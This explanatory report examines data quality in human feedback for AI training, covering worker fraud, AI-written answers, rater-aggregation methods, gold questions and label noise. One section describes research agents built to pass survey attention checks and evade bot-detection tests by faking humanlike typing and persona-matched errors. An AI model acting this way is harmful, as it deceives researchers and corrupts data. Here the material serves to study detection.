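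Joe Osborne, a spokesperson for Scale, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" for removing spam before anything reached customers. The safeguards could have worked even if the former workers are right, since Scale could have paid for spam and then removed it. The documents are good evidence that Scale had a serious spam problem and knew about it. They don't establish how much of the spam reached Google, and the details about pay and vetting rest on former workers' recollections.

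Scale's reply is also less convincing about credentials than about gibberish. A filter can remove gibberish fairly easily, but a fluent answer about organic chemistry from someone who never studied it looks much like an expert's. The GPQA results suggest that such an answer is much more likely to be wrong.

### Disguised locations and rented accounts

The "bots" that worried survey researchers were often people in another country. Leib Litman, who co-founded the survey company CloudResearch, and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant. Among the workers with a record of poor data, 96% used the Indian names. According to the Association for Psychological Science article, Litman's team also invited suspicious respondents to video calls and found real people on the other end. The team also found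 Facebook posts in which people traded Mechanical Turk worker IDs. CloudResearch sells protection against such fraud, but the pictures and video calls are still persuasive evidence.

Vendors pay different rates in different countries for similar work, which gives workers a strong motive to hide where they live. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated the resulting black market undercover, focusing on Outlier, Scale's platform for expert data work. Its reporters found people on Facebook and WhatsApp selling accounts registered in richer countries, or renting them out for a share of the earnings.

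In one test, a reporter tried to buy an Outlier account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The seller asked for $70, then another $30, then another $50, and never handed over the login. In a second test, a reporter posed as an account owner offering 40% of the earnings to whoever did the work. Six people in Kenya responded. One said that the owner of a Canadian account already paid 50%, which at $35 an hour would be $17.50. Another, who claimed to run a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 accounts.

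These claims come from people trying to make a sale, at least one of whom was a swindler, so they are poor evidence of how many accounts are traded. It is much clearer that a market exists. Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake accounts for data work, about 40 of which were removed for breaking the site's rules. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it promptly investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. It did not directly answer whether it could be certain that the person who signs up also does the tasks.

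People who rent accounts can still do good work. The man with the Canadian account told AlgorithmWatch that poor work gets accounts suspended, so someone who pays for access has a reason to be careful. If the task is a mathematics problem, it may not matter to the developer that the answer comes from Nairobi. But a developer that wants to know what Canadians find offensive gets the wrong person's opinion, and if that person is using forty accounts, the developer may mistake the repeated answers for agreement among forty people.

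There is less evidence that workers share the answers to qualification tests. Litman found social networks where people swap advice on getting into paid surveys, which is similar but not the same. Cheating workers would benefit greatly from sharing answers, because one leaked answer key lets any number of unqualified people pass and makes honest applicants without it look worse by comparison.

### AI-written answers

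Chatbots let workers produce plausible text easily, and workers soon started using them. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, of the Swiss university EPFL, ran their summarising task around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared. They ended up with 46 different summaries from 44 workers and estimated that between 33% and 46% were written by AI.

Existing detection tools were not accurate enough. GPTZero, one of the best known, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. They therefore trained a small language model specifically to detect ChatGPT summaries, using 128 summaries that people had written for an earlier study and 320 that ChatGPT had written from the same instructions. It told the two kinds apart with 99% accuracy, or 97% when the summaries were of abstracts it hadn't seen before.

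The two estimates use different thresholds for counting a summary as synthetic. The detector gave 21 of the 46 summaries at least a 50% chance of being synthetic, and 15 a chance of about 98% or more. Because there were so few summaries, the margins of error are wide, and the lower estimate could be as low as 20% and the higher one as high as 61%.

The researchers then checked the results against a record of the workers' keystrokes, which the detector had not used. Only five summaries involved no pasting, and the detector had marked all five as human. Many workers had pasted chunks of the original abstract, so pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use. However, 13 of the pasted summaries had less than a tenth of their text in common with the abstract, so they probably came from a chatbot, and the detector had marked ten of them as synthetic.

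*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) was a second, larger study that used Prolific instead of Mechanical Turk. The researchers first gave the task to 168 people without mentioning AI, and estimated that about a third used it. They then split 720 people into nine groups to test ways of discouraging AI use. With no restrictions, the estimate was 27.6%. A direct request not to use AI lowered it to 24.0%, while a vaguer request for people's own words had no measurable effect. Combining the direct request with an obstacle, either blocking copy and paste or showing the abstract as an image, lowered the estimate to about 16%.

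Of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use, such as an impossibly fast finish or stray text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it when asked afterwards.

The AI-written summaries were also better by one measure, keeping 40% of the keywords that carried the abstracts' essential information, against 31% for summaries that the detector judged human. Honest-looking workers who had received the direct request kept fewer of these keywords than those who hadn't. A vendor that grades only the quality of each answer might therefore promote workers who cheat. But the synthetic summaries were much more alike, a loss that appears only across many answers. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out another problem, which is that an AI agent can write fluently and at length about a shampoo it has never used.

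### Newer measurements

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy on both platforms for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They flagged anyone who copied text out of the survey and pasted new text in at least once, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted to using AI. Nearly everyone they flagged was on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of participants there also had internet addresses closely related to someone else's, which may mean that groups were working together. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of the other participants.

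The suspected AI users took about ten minutes on average and everyone else about six, though that gap could be due to chance or a difference between the platforms. Some may have used AI to save effort rather than time. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless replies, such as answering "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. The block seems to have pushed some people from using AI to giving useless replies.

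Two studies from 2026 looked for AI agents that fill in whole surveys by themselves. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 AI-detection tests to users of seven platforms and to 211 people surveyed in person, and based their estimates on the five tests that best separated AI agents from people. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes the other study, which used a Prolific detection tool.

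| Study | What counted as a sign of AI | Mechanical Turk | Prolific or others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | Summary that a detector judged synthetic | 33–46% | not measured |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | Summary that a detector judged synthetic | not measured | 28–35% on Prolific |
| Xu and Malkin, mid-2025 | Suspicious copying and pasting, or an admission | 84% | 8% on Prolific |
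| Prolific's study, 2026 (Retraction Watch) | Flag from Prolific's own tool | about 16% | under 1% across 12 other companies |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Failing any of the five best tests | 41% | 6% on Prolific, 9–20% on five others |

The figures for Mechanical Turk differ so much partly because the studies counted different things. Xu and Malkin would count a person who gets a chatbot to write one paragraph, but a test for autonomous agents might well miss that person. People can also fail such tests without using AI, as 2.4% of Zhang and colleagues' in-person group did, and Prolific's 6% was statistically indistinguishable from that. The fall on Prolific from about 30% to 8% does not show that its users have become more honest, because the tasks differed. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious work that a chatbot does well, while most people can easily say what they think about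 drones.

Prolific's study deserves extra caution because the company paid for it and outsiders can't inspect its tool. Still, Mechanical Turk does far worse than its rivals in every comparison in the table. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of July 2026.

### A survey-taker that passed nearly every check

Much of the recent alarm goes back to an experiment by Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) describes an AI agent he built that could complete a survey from start to finish. One part reads each page and enters the answers with human-looking pauses and typing mistakes. The other is a language model that answers as an invented person with a set age, income, education and home state, and keeps track of that person's earlier answers.

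The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It could also give wrong answers to fit a persona. When Westwood asked for the capitals of American states, the agent got about 96% right when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree but only 30% when posing as someone who hadn't finished high school. Westwood also told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

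Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the experiment proves less than its title suggests, because completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that verifies identities and watches for odd patterns over many surveys. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their distinction is still sound. Westwood showed what an agent can do in one survey, but did not show how many agents are taking surveys.

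Zhang and colleagues' results offer some support to both sides. They asked independent experts to build agents that would escape detection. The tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know what the tests were. One designer knew all five tests and could practise on them. That designer's agent was never caught, although it did not attempt one of the tests, a standard anti-bot check. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

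Low pay limits what anyone could earn by using an agent to fill in surveys, but AI developers now pay experts far more. A lawyer on $400 an hour earns $150 in 22.5 minutes, so a running cost of $6 wouldn't deter anyone. The agent would still have to write legal criteria good enough to pass review, which is harder than filling in a survey.

### Fired for using AI to train AI

Contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs for using AI in their work, according to *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). The article draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors, two of whom worked for Mercor. Two of the three said that people had been dismissed or taken off projects for using AI. One said it happens "all the time" and is the quickest way to get removed.

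Another contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which referred to problems with the "authenticity" of their work. "I just needed a little boost," the contractor said, adding that the job brought no joy or sense of contributing to society. That explanation fits the incentive model fairly well, though using AI spared the contractor effort and boredom as much as it saved time.

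The documents include rules for reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work. Reviewers may not use AI, even Grammarly or automatic translation, to review work or write comments. They also may not use AI detection tools, which the document calls unreliable. They are supposed to look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and to judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. They must not tell a worker why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

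The last rule is a sensible way to keep the checks useful, but it leaves an innocent worker with nothing specific to answer, and reviewers who judge by reading alone will sometimes be wrong. Two researchers in Xu and Malkin's study tried to spot AI answers this way, and one in five of the people they suspected had shown none of the study's main signs of AI use. Nobody checks the similar judgments that workers make on Slack. According to one contractor, they often post an example there and ask whether it is AI, and usually conclude that it is.

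Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes any expert it confirms has done so. The company therefore agrees that the practice exists, but the number of dismissals is unclear. One contractor spoke of "tons" in a group of thousands, which is too vague to give a figure.

### Deliberate sabotage

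A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to damage the model. At other times they paid no attention and chose at random. They had felt guilty about doing the work at first, and weren't sure the sabotage made much difference when hundreds of other people were rating too.

A worker who deliberately picks the worse response does more harm than one who picks at random, because a reversed choice cancels an honest judgement instead of diluting it. Sabotage is hard to detect in a single comparison, where it looks the same as unusual taste, but a long run of reversed choices would stand out more than a long run of random ones.

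This anonymous account is almost the only public evidence of sabotage by paid raters. It is plausible, since many data workers dislike the companies they work for or fear that they are training their replacements. But workers who want to keep their jobs have a financial reason not to sabotage the work. The formula for cheating doesn't apply to a saboteur who gains only satisfaction from a bad answer.

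### Why nobody knows how common gaming is

Almost every published rate of gaming comes from short survey or summary-writing tasks that academics posted on open platforms. The big vendors' projects differ from these in pay, length, monitoring and the workers they attract, so a rate from Mechanical Turk may not hold for lawyers at Mercor. Vendors have the relevant data but don't publish it, and confidentiality agreements stop their workers from talking openly.

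Even the vendors know only how many people they have caught. If a company removes 3% of its workers for using AI, the true rate could be 3% if it catches everyone or 30% if it catches one in ten. Some of those removed may also be innocent. The count also depends on the rules, since a project that bans Grammarly will find more violations than one that allows it.

Most people who offer estimates also have a stake in them. Prolific and CloudResearch sell access to human respondents, and vendors sell assurance that experts did the work. Dismissed workers may have grievances, and researchers and journalists get more attention for alarming results. A vendor could get a better estimate by inviting a random sample of its workers to do a day's ordinary tasks in a supervised room, then comparing the results with what they submit from home.

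## Which checks on rater quality work, and what do they miss?

A buyer who can't tell which raters are careless can still ask several of them the same question and take the majority answer. If a question has two possible answers and five raters are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. Three raters would give 78% and nine about 90%, so the benefit of adding raters shrinks as the group grows.

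The Marquis de Condorcet published this reasoning in 1785, in a work on voting. It also shows that majority voting lowers accuracy when raters are wrong more often than right. If five raters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time. Ordinary raters may well do that badly on some confidently worded errors, and more votes would then make the labels worse.

Voting reduces random slips by both people and AI models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that using the majority of several people's labels, instead of one person's, raised agreement with AI models by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Using the majority of several models' labels raised it by 0.07. The paper warns that a majority can overrule a reasonable minority reading. On questions of taste or values, a buyer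 who keeps only the majority answer loses the disagreement that the DICES researchers recruited many raters to capture.

### Weighting raters by accuracy

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight raters by accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. It works like this:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as provisionally right.
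2. Estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, such as calling a harmful reply harmless.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer, so that more accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time says A, and two who are right 60% of the time say B. If A is correct, the chance of getting those three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, A is now four times as likely as B, with a probability of 80%. Six of the weaker raters would have to say B before B became more likely than A.

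Dawid–Skene can be substantially more accurate than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated groups of twelve raters, with three of them labelling each item. When the raters were a mixture of good and mediocre, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7% of the true labels and majority voting 85.4%. When raters found one category harder than the other, the figures were 88.1% and 79.4%. Giving each rater a single overall reliability score did no better than majority voting in either case, so the gain came from estimating each kind of mistake separately.

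Those simulated raters made their mistakes independently, as the method assumes. Results with real raters are more mixed. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which plain majority voting beat Dawid–Skene when 10 to 20 fairly good raters labelled each item. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) found that the confidence scores from methods that weight votes don't match how often those methods are right, and that a standard correction didn't fix this. A buyer who sends only low-confidence items to an expert may therefore send the wrong ones.

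Dawid–Skene can also rate experts as unreliable. If four laypeople share a misconception about drug doses and a pharmacist disagrees with them, the method starts from the laypeople's wrong answer and estimates that the pharmacist is the unreliable one. One remedy is to start with some answers that people have already checked. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels this way when combining the outputs of two AI classifiers.

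### When raters share their mistakes

Chatbots make it much less safe to assume that raters judge independently. In the earlier example, five raters were each right 70% of the time. If two of them paste every question into the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, the same as with three independent raters. If a third rater starts copying too, the chatbot decides every vote and accuracy falls to 70%, the same as with a single rater.

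Dawid–Skene makes this worse. The three copied answers always form the majority, so the method rates the copiers as perfect and the two honest raters as mediocre.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent AI raters' mistakes are. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human raters counted as correct. If the models had made their mistakes independently, their majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, practically the same as the best single model at 71.8%. Combining their votes with Dawid–Skene instead gave 70.7%.

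Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been around 0.02%. Choosing models from different developers didn't solve the problem, since the two models in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors came from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

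Human panels did better, with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes from ten people. This comparison probably overstates human performance slightly, because the same pool of people defined the right answers. It also assumes that the raters worked separately, but once they use chatbots, their panel will start to resemble Kohli's.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Weighted voting is the best rule if judges err independently, but independence is often implausible for models that share training data and design. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that using the majority label from five models slightly lowered agreement with crowd workers' majority labels.

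Questions with known answers can help expose copying. Two independent raters who each get 90% of these questions right should both miss the same question about 1% of the time. If this happens 8% of the time, they may be sharing a source, though some questions may instead be hard for everyone or have the wrong official answer.

### Gold questions

Gold questions are tasks with known answers that a vendor mixes in with real work to test each rater. With ten two-choice gold questions and a pass mark of eight, a rater who guesses will pass about 5% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time will pass about 93% of the time. Requiring ten out of ten would stop nearly every guesser, but it would also fail about two-thirds of the raters who are right 90% of the time.

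These figures are based on fixed rater effort, but raters who know about a test can adjust to it. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They used a principal-agent model, the standard economic model of one party (the principal) paying another (the agent) for effort the principal can't see. In their version, an AI company inspects n of a rater's answers and pays a bonus if those answers pass a test.

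In ordinary statistics, a test like this becomes reliable very quickly as the number of answers inspected grows. But a rater who knows that careful work will almost certainly pass can take a little less care without much risk to the bonus. The more answers the company inspects, the closer the rater can safely get to the pass mark, where luck still decides who gets paid.

The company's loss from not seeing raters' effort therefore shrinks slowly, at a rate of Θ(1/√(n log n)), where n is the number of answers it inspects and Θ means "in proportion to, give or take a constant factor". To halve its loss, the company has to inspect more than three times as many answers, for example about 320 instead of 100.

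A companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows that a bonus that rises steadily with the share of good answers does better than one tied to a pass mark. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers inspected, so inspecting twice as many halves it. No other pay scheme can improve on that rate. This is fairly intuitive, because a steadily rising bonus has no pass mark for raters to aim just above. The result depends on raters being able to adjust their effort finely. If they could choose only between a few fixed levels, such as working and not working, a pass mark would be better.

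The gold-question paper draws two criteria from its model. A gold question should have an answer that is certain, because otherwise a vendor can't tell a careless rater from one with unusual taste. It should also have the same format as ordinary tasks, so that raters treat both alike.

To find gold questions, Liu and colleagues used a reward model to pick out comparisons where one answer was almost certainly better. On most of six public datasets, the model agreed with human labels more than 90% of the time on the tenth of items where it was most certain. They suggest that experts then review the candidates, which would be wise because a reward model that has learnt to favour confident wording could select gold questions that reward raters for the same bias.

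In a test of the idea, 90 people on Prolific each picked the safer of two chatbot answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added sentence telling them which answer to pick, a common attention check in surveys.

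People who passed the disguised gold questions were right on 92.2% of the other comparisons, and people who failed them were right on 81.1%. For the open instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was therefore 11 points with the disguised questions and 7 with the open instructions, but that difference could easily be chance, since each person made only seven other comparisons. A conscientious person might also have failed one of the open checks that the paper prints, because the added sentence tells people to pick an answer that encourages harassing an ex on social media, although the task was to choose the safer answer.

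The experiment gives modest evidence that gold questions help identify people who are already doing good work. It doesn't show that they make anyone work harder, because both groups could earn the bonus.

Gold questions have other weaknesses. The two criteria conflict, because questions with certain answers tend to be easy, and a rater can get those right while guessing at close calls. Workers can also identify gold questions by comparing notes, as Alessandro Checco and colleagues showed in 2018, because vendors reuse them more often than ordinary tasks. And the official answers may be wrong, as some were in Humanity's Last Exam, so a careful rater can be marked down for a correct answer.

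### Comparing raters with experts, or with themselves

Many preference comparisons have no certain answer, so the usual check is to have an expert judge a sample of a rater's comparisons and see how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues show in their companion paper that this reveals little about a rater who is only somewhat careless.

Suppose a careful rater agrees with the expert 73% of the time. A rater who takes care over 80% of comparisons and guesses at the rest will agree 68.4% of the time. It takes about 1,050 inspected comparisons to tell the two apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, although 45 would be enough to catch someone who guessed every time. An inspector who knew exactly how contested each comparison was could manage with fewer, but according to the paper would still need roughly 100 to 500 on three of the four datasets it examined. If the rater does 1,000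 comparisons a week, the company would be paying the expert to redo a large part of that work.

The paper's alternative is to give raters some comparisons twice and see whether they repeat their choices. If careful raters do so 95% of the time, a rater who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons will do so 86% of the time, and about 110 repeated comparisons are enough to tell the two apart. The check requires no expert and doesn't penalize raters with unusual taste, as long as their taste is stable.

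Consistency is weak evidence of quality, though. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass a consistency check, and so will a saboteur who always picks the worse one. A rater who pastes both comparisons into a chatbot will very probably pass too.

### Paying for honesty when nobody knows the answer

Economists have proposed another solution, peer prediction, which pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers. Paying only for agreement would fail, because two raters judging whether chatbot replies are harmful could both earn the maximum by calling every reply harmless.

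In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a fix, building on 2005 work by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser. Two raters earn a point if their answers match on a reply they have both judged, but lose a point if their answers match on two different replies. Raters who call everything harmless always match in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. If half the replies are harmful, and honest raters match 80% of the time on the same reply and 50% of the time on different ones, they earn an average of 0.30 points. Raters who answer at random earn nothing on average.

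In the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, each person gives an opinion and guesses how many other people share it. People score higher for opinions that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 40% of raters say a joke is funny, but the group's average prediction was 25%. In a simplified version of the score, raters who answered "funny" get ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, and those who answered "not funny" get ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. Raters also get points for predicting well.

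This works because people reasonably treat their own reaction as evidence about everybody else's. Someone who laughed will expect more laughter than someone who didn't, and so will think the group's average prediction is too low. Honesty is then the best strategy even for someone who expects to be in the minority.

These schemes are little used, probably because they cost too much for the benefit. They need several people to judge the same items, and the truth serum adds a second question to every task. It is also hard to explain to a worker why a sincere answer earned less than a colleague's. The proofs rest on assumptions about raters' beliefs that may not hold in a real workforce.

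Chatbots have added a more serious problem. In the harmful-reply example, two raters who submit the same chatbot's answers will agree every time on the same reply and about half the time on unrelated replies, so they earn 0.50 points on average, considerably more than the honest pair.

### Expert review and AI judges

Having experts discuss their answers is slow, but it can catch mistakes that voting would only average out. For their *TASTE* test, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers independently scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

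Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's judgements with those of members of the other pair, who hadn't been in the same conversation. Agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% for revised judgements that the researcher was strongly confident in. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a short conversation can easily fix.

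The final test kept only 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and estimated human agreement on these was 77%, so part of the improvement came from dropping close calls. That is reasonable for a test, but a research funder would still have to decide the close calls.

The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. There were so few pairs that each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, and nearly all the models tested scored too close to chance for the difference to mean much. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, so it may have more judgement than its overall score indicates.

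A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor the model a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. This is a good reason not to treat 60% as a ceiling, but a developer still couldn't have replaced these experts with that model in that set-up.

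AI models do much better at simpler labelling. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues in which ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers, at a thirtieth of the cost. The workers came from Mechanical Turk, which made them a fairly weak comparison, but models have improved a great deal since then. For routine classification, ordinary crowd workers are now worth paying mostly to check the AI or to find out what people think.

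AI judges also have biases that are easy to test for. *Ideation Arena* (2026) had 11 models compare pairs of research proposals, then swapped the order and asked again. Ten of them gave the same verdict between 70.6% and 92.5% of the time. The eleventh, the older GPT-4o, did so only 45.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from random choice, which suggests that it often chose by position. Buyers can run every comparison in both orders and discard verdicts that change, but this doesn't catch mistakes that a model makes in both orders.

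### Combining people with AI

AI labels are cheaper than human labels, so it makes sense to save people for the cases where they help most. CrowdAgent (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this automatically. Language models label everything first, smaller models look for likely errors, and people get a varied selection of the items that remain uncertain. The system uses hidden gold questions to track how well each source performs.

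On one task, sorting social media posts about disasters, CrowdAgent reached 89.4% accuracy with people labelling 15% of the items, compared with 69.2% for GPT-4o mini alone. The three rounds of human labelling each added nearly three points and together accounted for about two-thirds of the $12 total cost. Much of the gain came from having people label well-chosen items, since an older, simpler selection method reached 88.2% with the same amount of human labelling. CrowdAgent's lead was larger on most of the other tasks.

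*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Skywork, tested how much human filtering improves the data for a reward model. Having AI models filter a batch of preference comparisons raised the reward model's average test score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI models similar comparisons that people had already judged added 0.9 points.

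A second experiment helps to explain why the human work was so useful. The same raters worked on three similar batches of comparisons under different conditions:

| What raters had to work with | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 1.1 |
| Also a strict procedure, a search engine and AI tools | 3.2 |

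The three batches differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone worked on them, so the smallest gain may not be real. A person who only reads two answers and picks one, as in an ordinary preference comparison, may therefore add little more than an AI filter does. People were much more useful when they could look up facts and had instructions written for the question.

The raters in the last condition were using AI, which some of OpenAI's contractors were fired for doing. But Skywork knew about it and told raters when to use each tool, for example to run code or check a fact. It also banned them from leaving the whole decision to a model and held them responsible for the final judgement. Raters who consult the same model may still pick up the same mistake.

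### Pay, training and feedback

Besides checking raters' work, a vendor can try to improve it by paying them more or training them.

In the best-known experiment on pay, from 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts offered Mechanical Turk workers different rates to put traffic-camera pictures in order and to solve word puzzles. People did more work when the pay was higher, but they weren't more accurate. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money didn't motivate them to take more care. But paying for each completed puzzle produced better work, at lower cost, than paying for each word found.

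In 2015 Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues tested bonuses for good work, also on Mechanical Turk. The bonuses improved quality on tasks where extra effort helps, such as proofreading, as long as they were large enough to notice, but had no effect on some other tasks. A bonus can encourage raters to try harder, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. The GPQA results are consistent with this, since skilled people working outside their own field did badly even with plenty of time.

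Feedback also improved work in a 2012 experiment. Steven Dow and colleagues had crowd workers write reviews of six products they owned. Some workers got no feedback, some assessed their own work against a list of criteria, and some got comments from an expert. Self-assessment and expert comments both led to better reviews, and workers who heard from an expert revised more. Self-assessment costs a vendor almost nothing, so this result is useful for anyone on a small budget.

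The closest match to modern AI data work is a year-long IBM study, *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025). Raters held conversations with a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. They had to ask questions it was likely to get wrong, find the right passages and correct its answers. Seven in-house raters earned an hourly wage and could message or call the researchers directly. Forty outsourced raters earned money for each accepted conversation, and all questions and feedback went through a representative of their company.

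| Average per conversation | Outsourced, pilot | In-house, pilot | Outsourced, main phase | In-house, main phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with the chatbot | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Chatbot answers corrected | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

The two groups did similar work in the pilot. Both were then told that their conversations were too easy, and both improved, but the in-house group improved far more. Reviewers later accepted 87% of the in-house conversations and 69% of the outsourced ones. The real gap was wider, because the outsourcing company had already rejected 309 of its workers' 800 conversations. If the reviewed sample was typical, only about 42% of the outsourced work passed both checks. Reviewers also accepted 72% of a set of AI-generated conversations, although these drew on a narrower range of passages.

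Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to feedback, but acknowledge that this wasn't a controlled experiment. The in-house raters were mostly over 60 and had more experience, and they also did the reviewing, including of their own group's work. The pay schemes may matter just as much. Most outsourced raters said they finished a conversation in under 45 minutes, while every in-house rater reported taking at least that long. Raters who earn nothing extra for better than acceptable work have good reason to stop once a conversation is acceptable, as the principal-agent model predicts.

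The outsourced raters' self-assessments were unreliable. Some rated themselves proficient with this kind of chatbot but put the steps of the task in the wrong order. All seven in-house raters got the order right, though none claimed to be proficient.

This evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that raters will probably produce worse data if they can't ask questions, or if they earn the same for careful work as for barely acceptable work. No public experiment seems to have shown that low pay, stress or insecurity causes bad labels in AI work, and Mason and Watts's results are some evidence against a simple link between pay rate and accuracy.

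But their workers did short tasks over a short period, so the experiment couldn't measure who would still be there a year later. Five of IBM's seven in-house raters had done this kind of work for at least five years, while a minority of the outsourced raters who answered the survey had. If bad conditions drive experienced people away, the data could get worse even if everyone who stays works as carefully as before.

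## What does bad feedback do to the model trained on it?

The harm from bad feedback depends less on how many judgements are wrong than on whether the mistakes all point the same way. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, but the model learns a mistake that most raters share, and more judgements from similar raters only reinforce it.

### Noise and bias

Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, but a software fault flips 20% of the recorded choices at random. A keeps four-fifths of its own votes and gains a fifth of B's, so its recorded share is

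0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. An 80% preference gives a gap of ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, and a 68% preference gives ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. The reward model therefore learns only about half the true gap, but it still scores A higher, and would stop doing so only if the fault flipped at least half the choices.

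Guessing on a comparison does half as much damage as flipping its label, because a guess is right half the time. Liu and colleagues model a careless judgement as a coin toss, so raters who guess on 40% of comparisons have the same effect as a fault that flips the labels on 20%.

Noise increases the number of comparisons a developer needs. For a 95% chance that the majority favours A, it takes seven comparisons without the fault and about 20 with it. Noise also shrinks large gaps more than small ones. If 99% of careful raters would reject a dreadful answer, the same fault cuts the recorded figure to 79% and the gap from 4.6 to 1.35. The reward model therefore learns that the answer is only somewhat worse.

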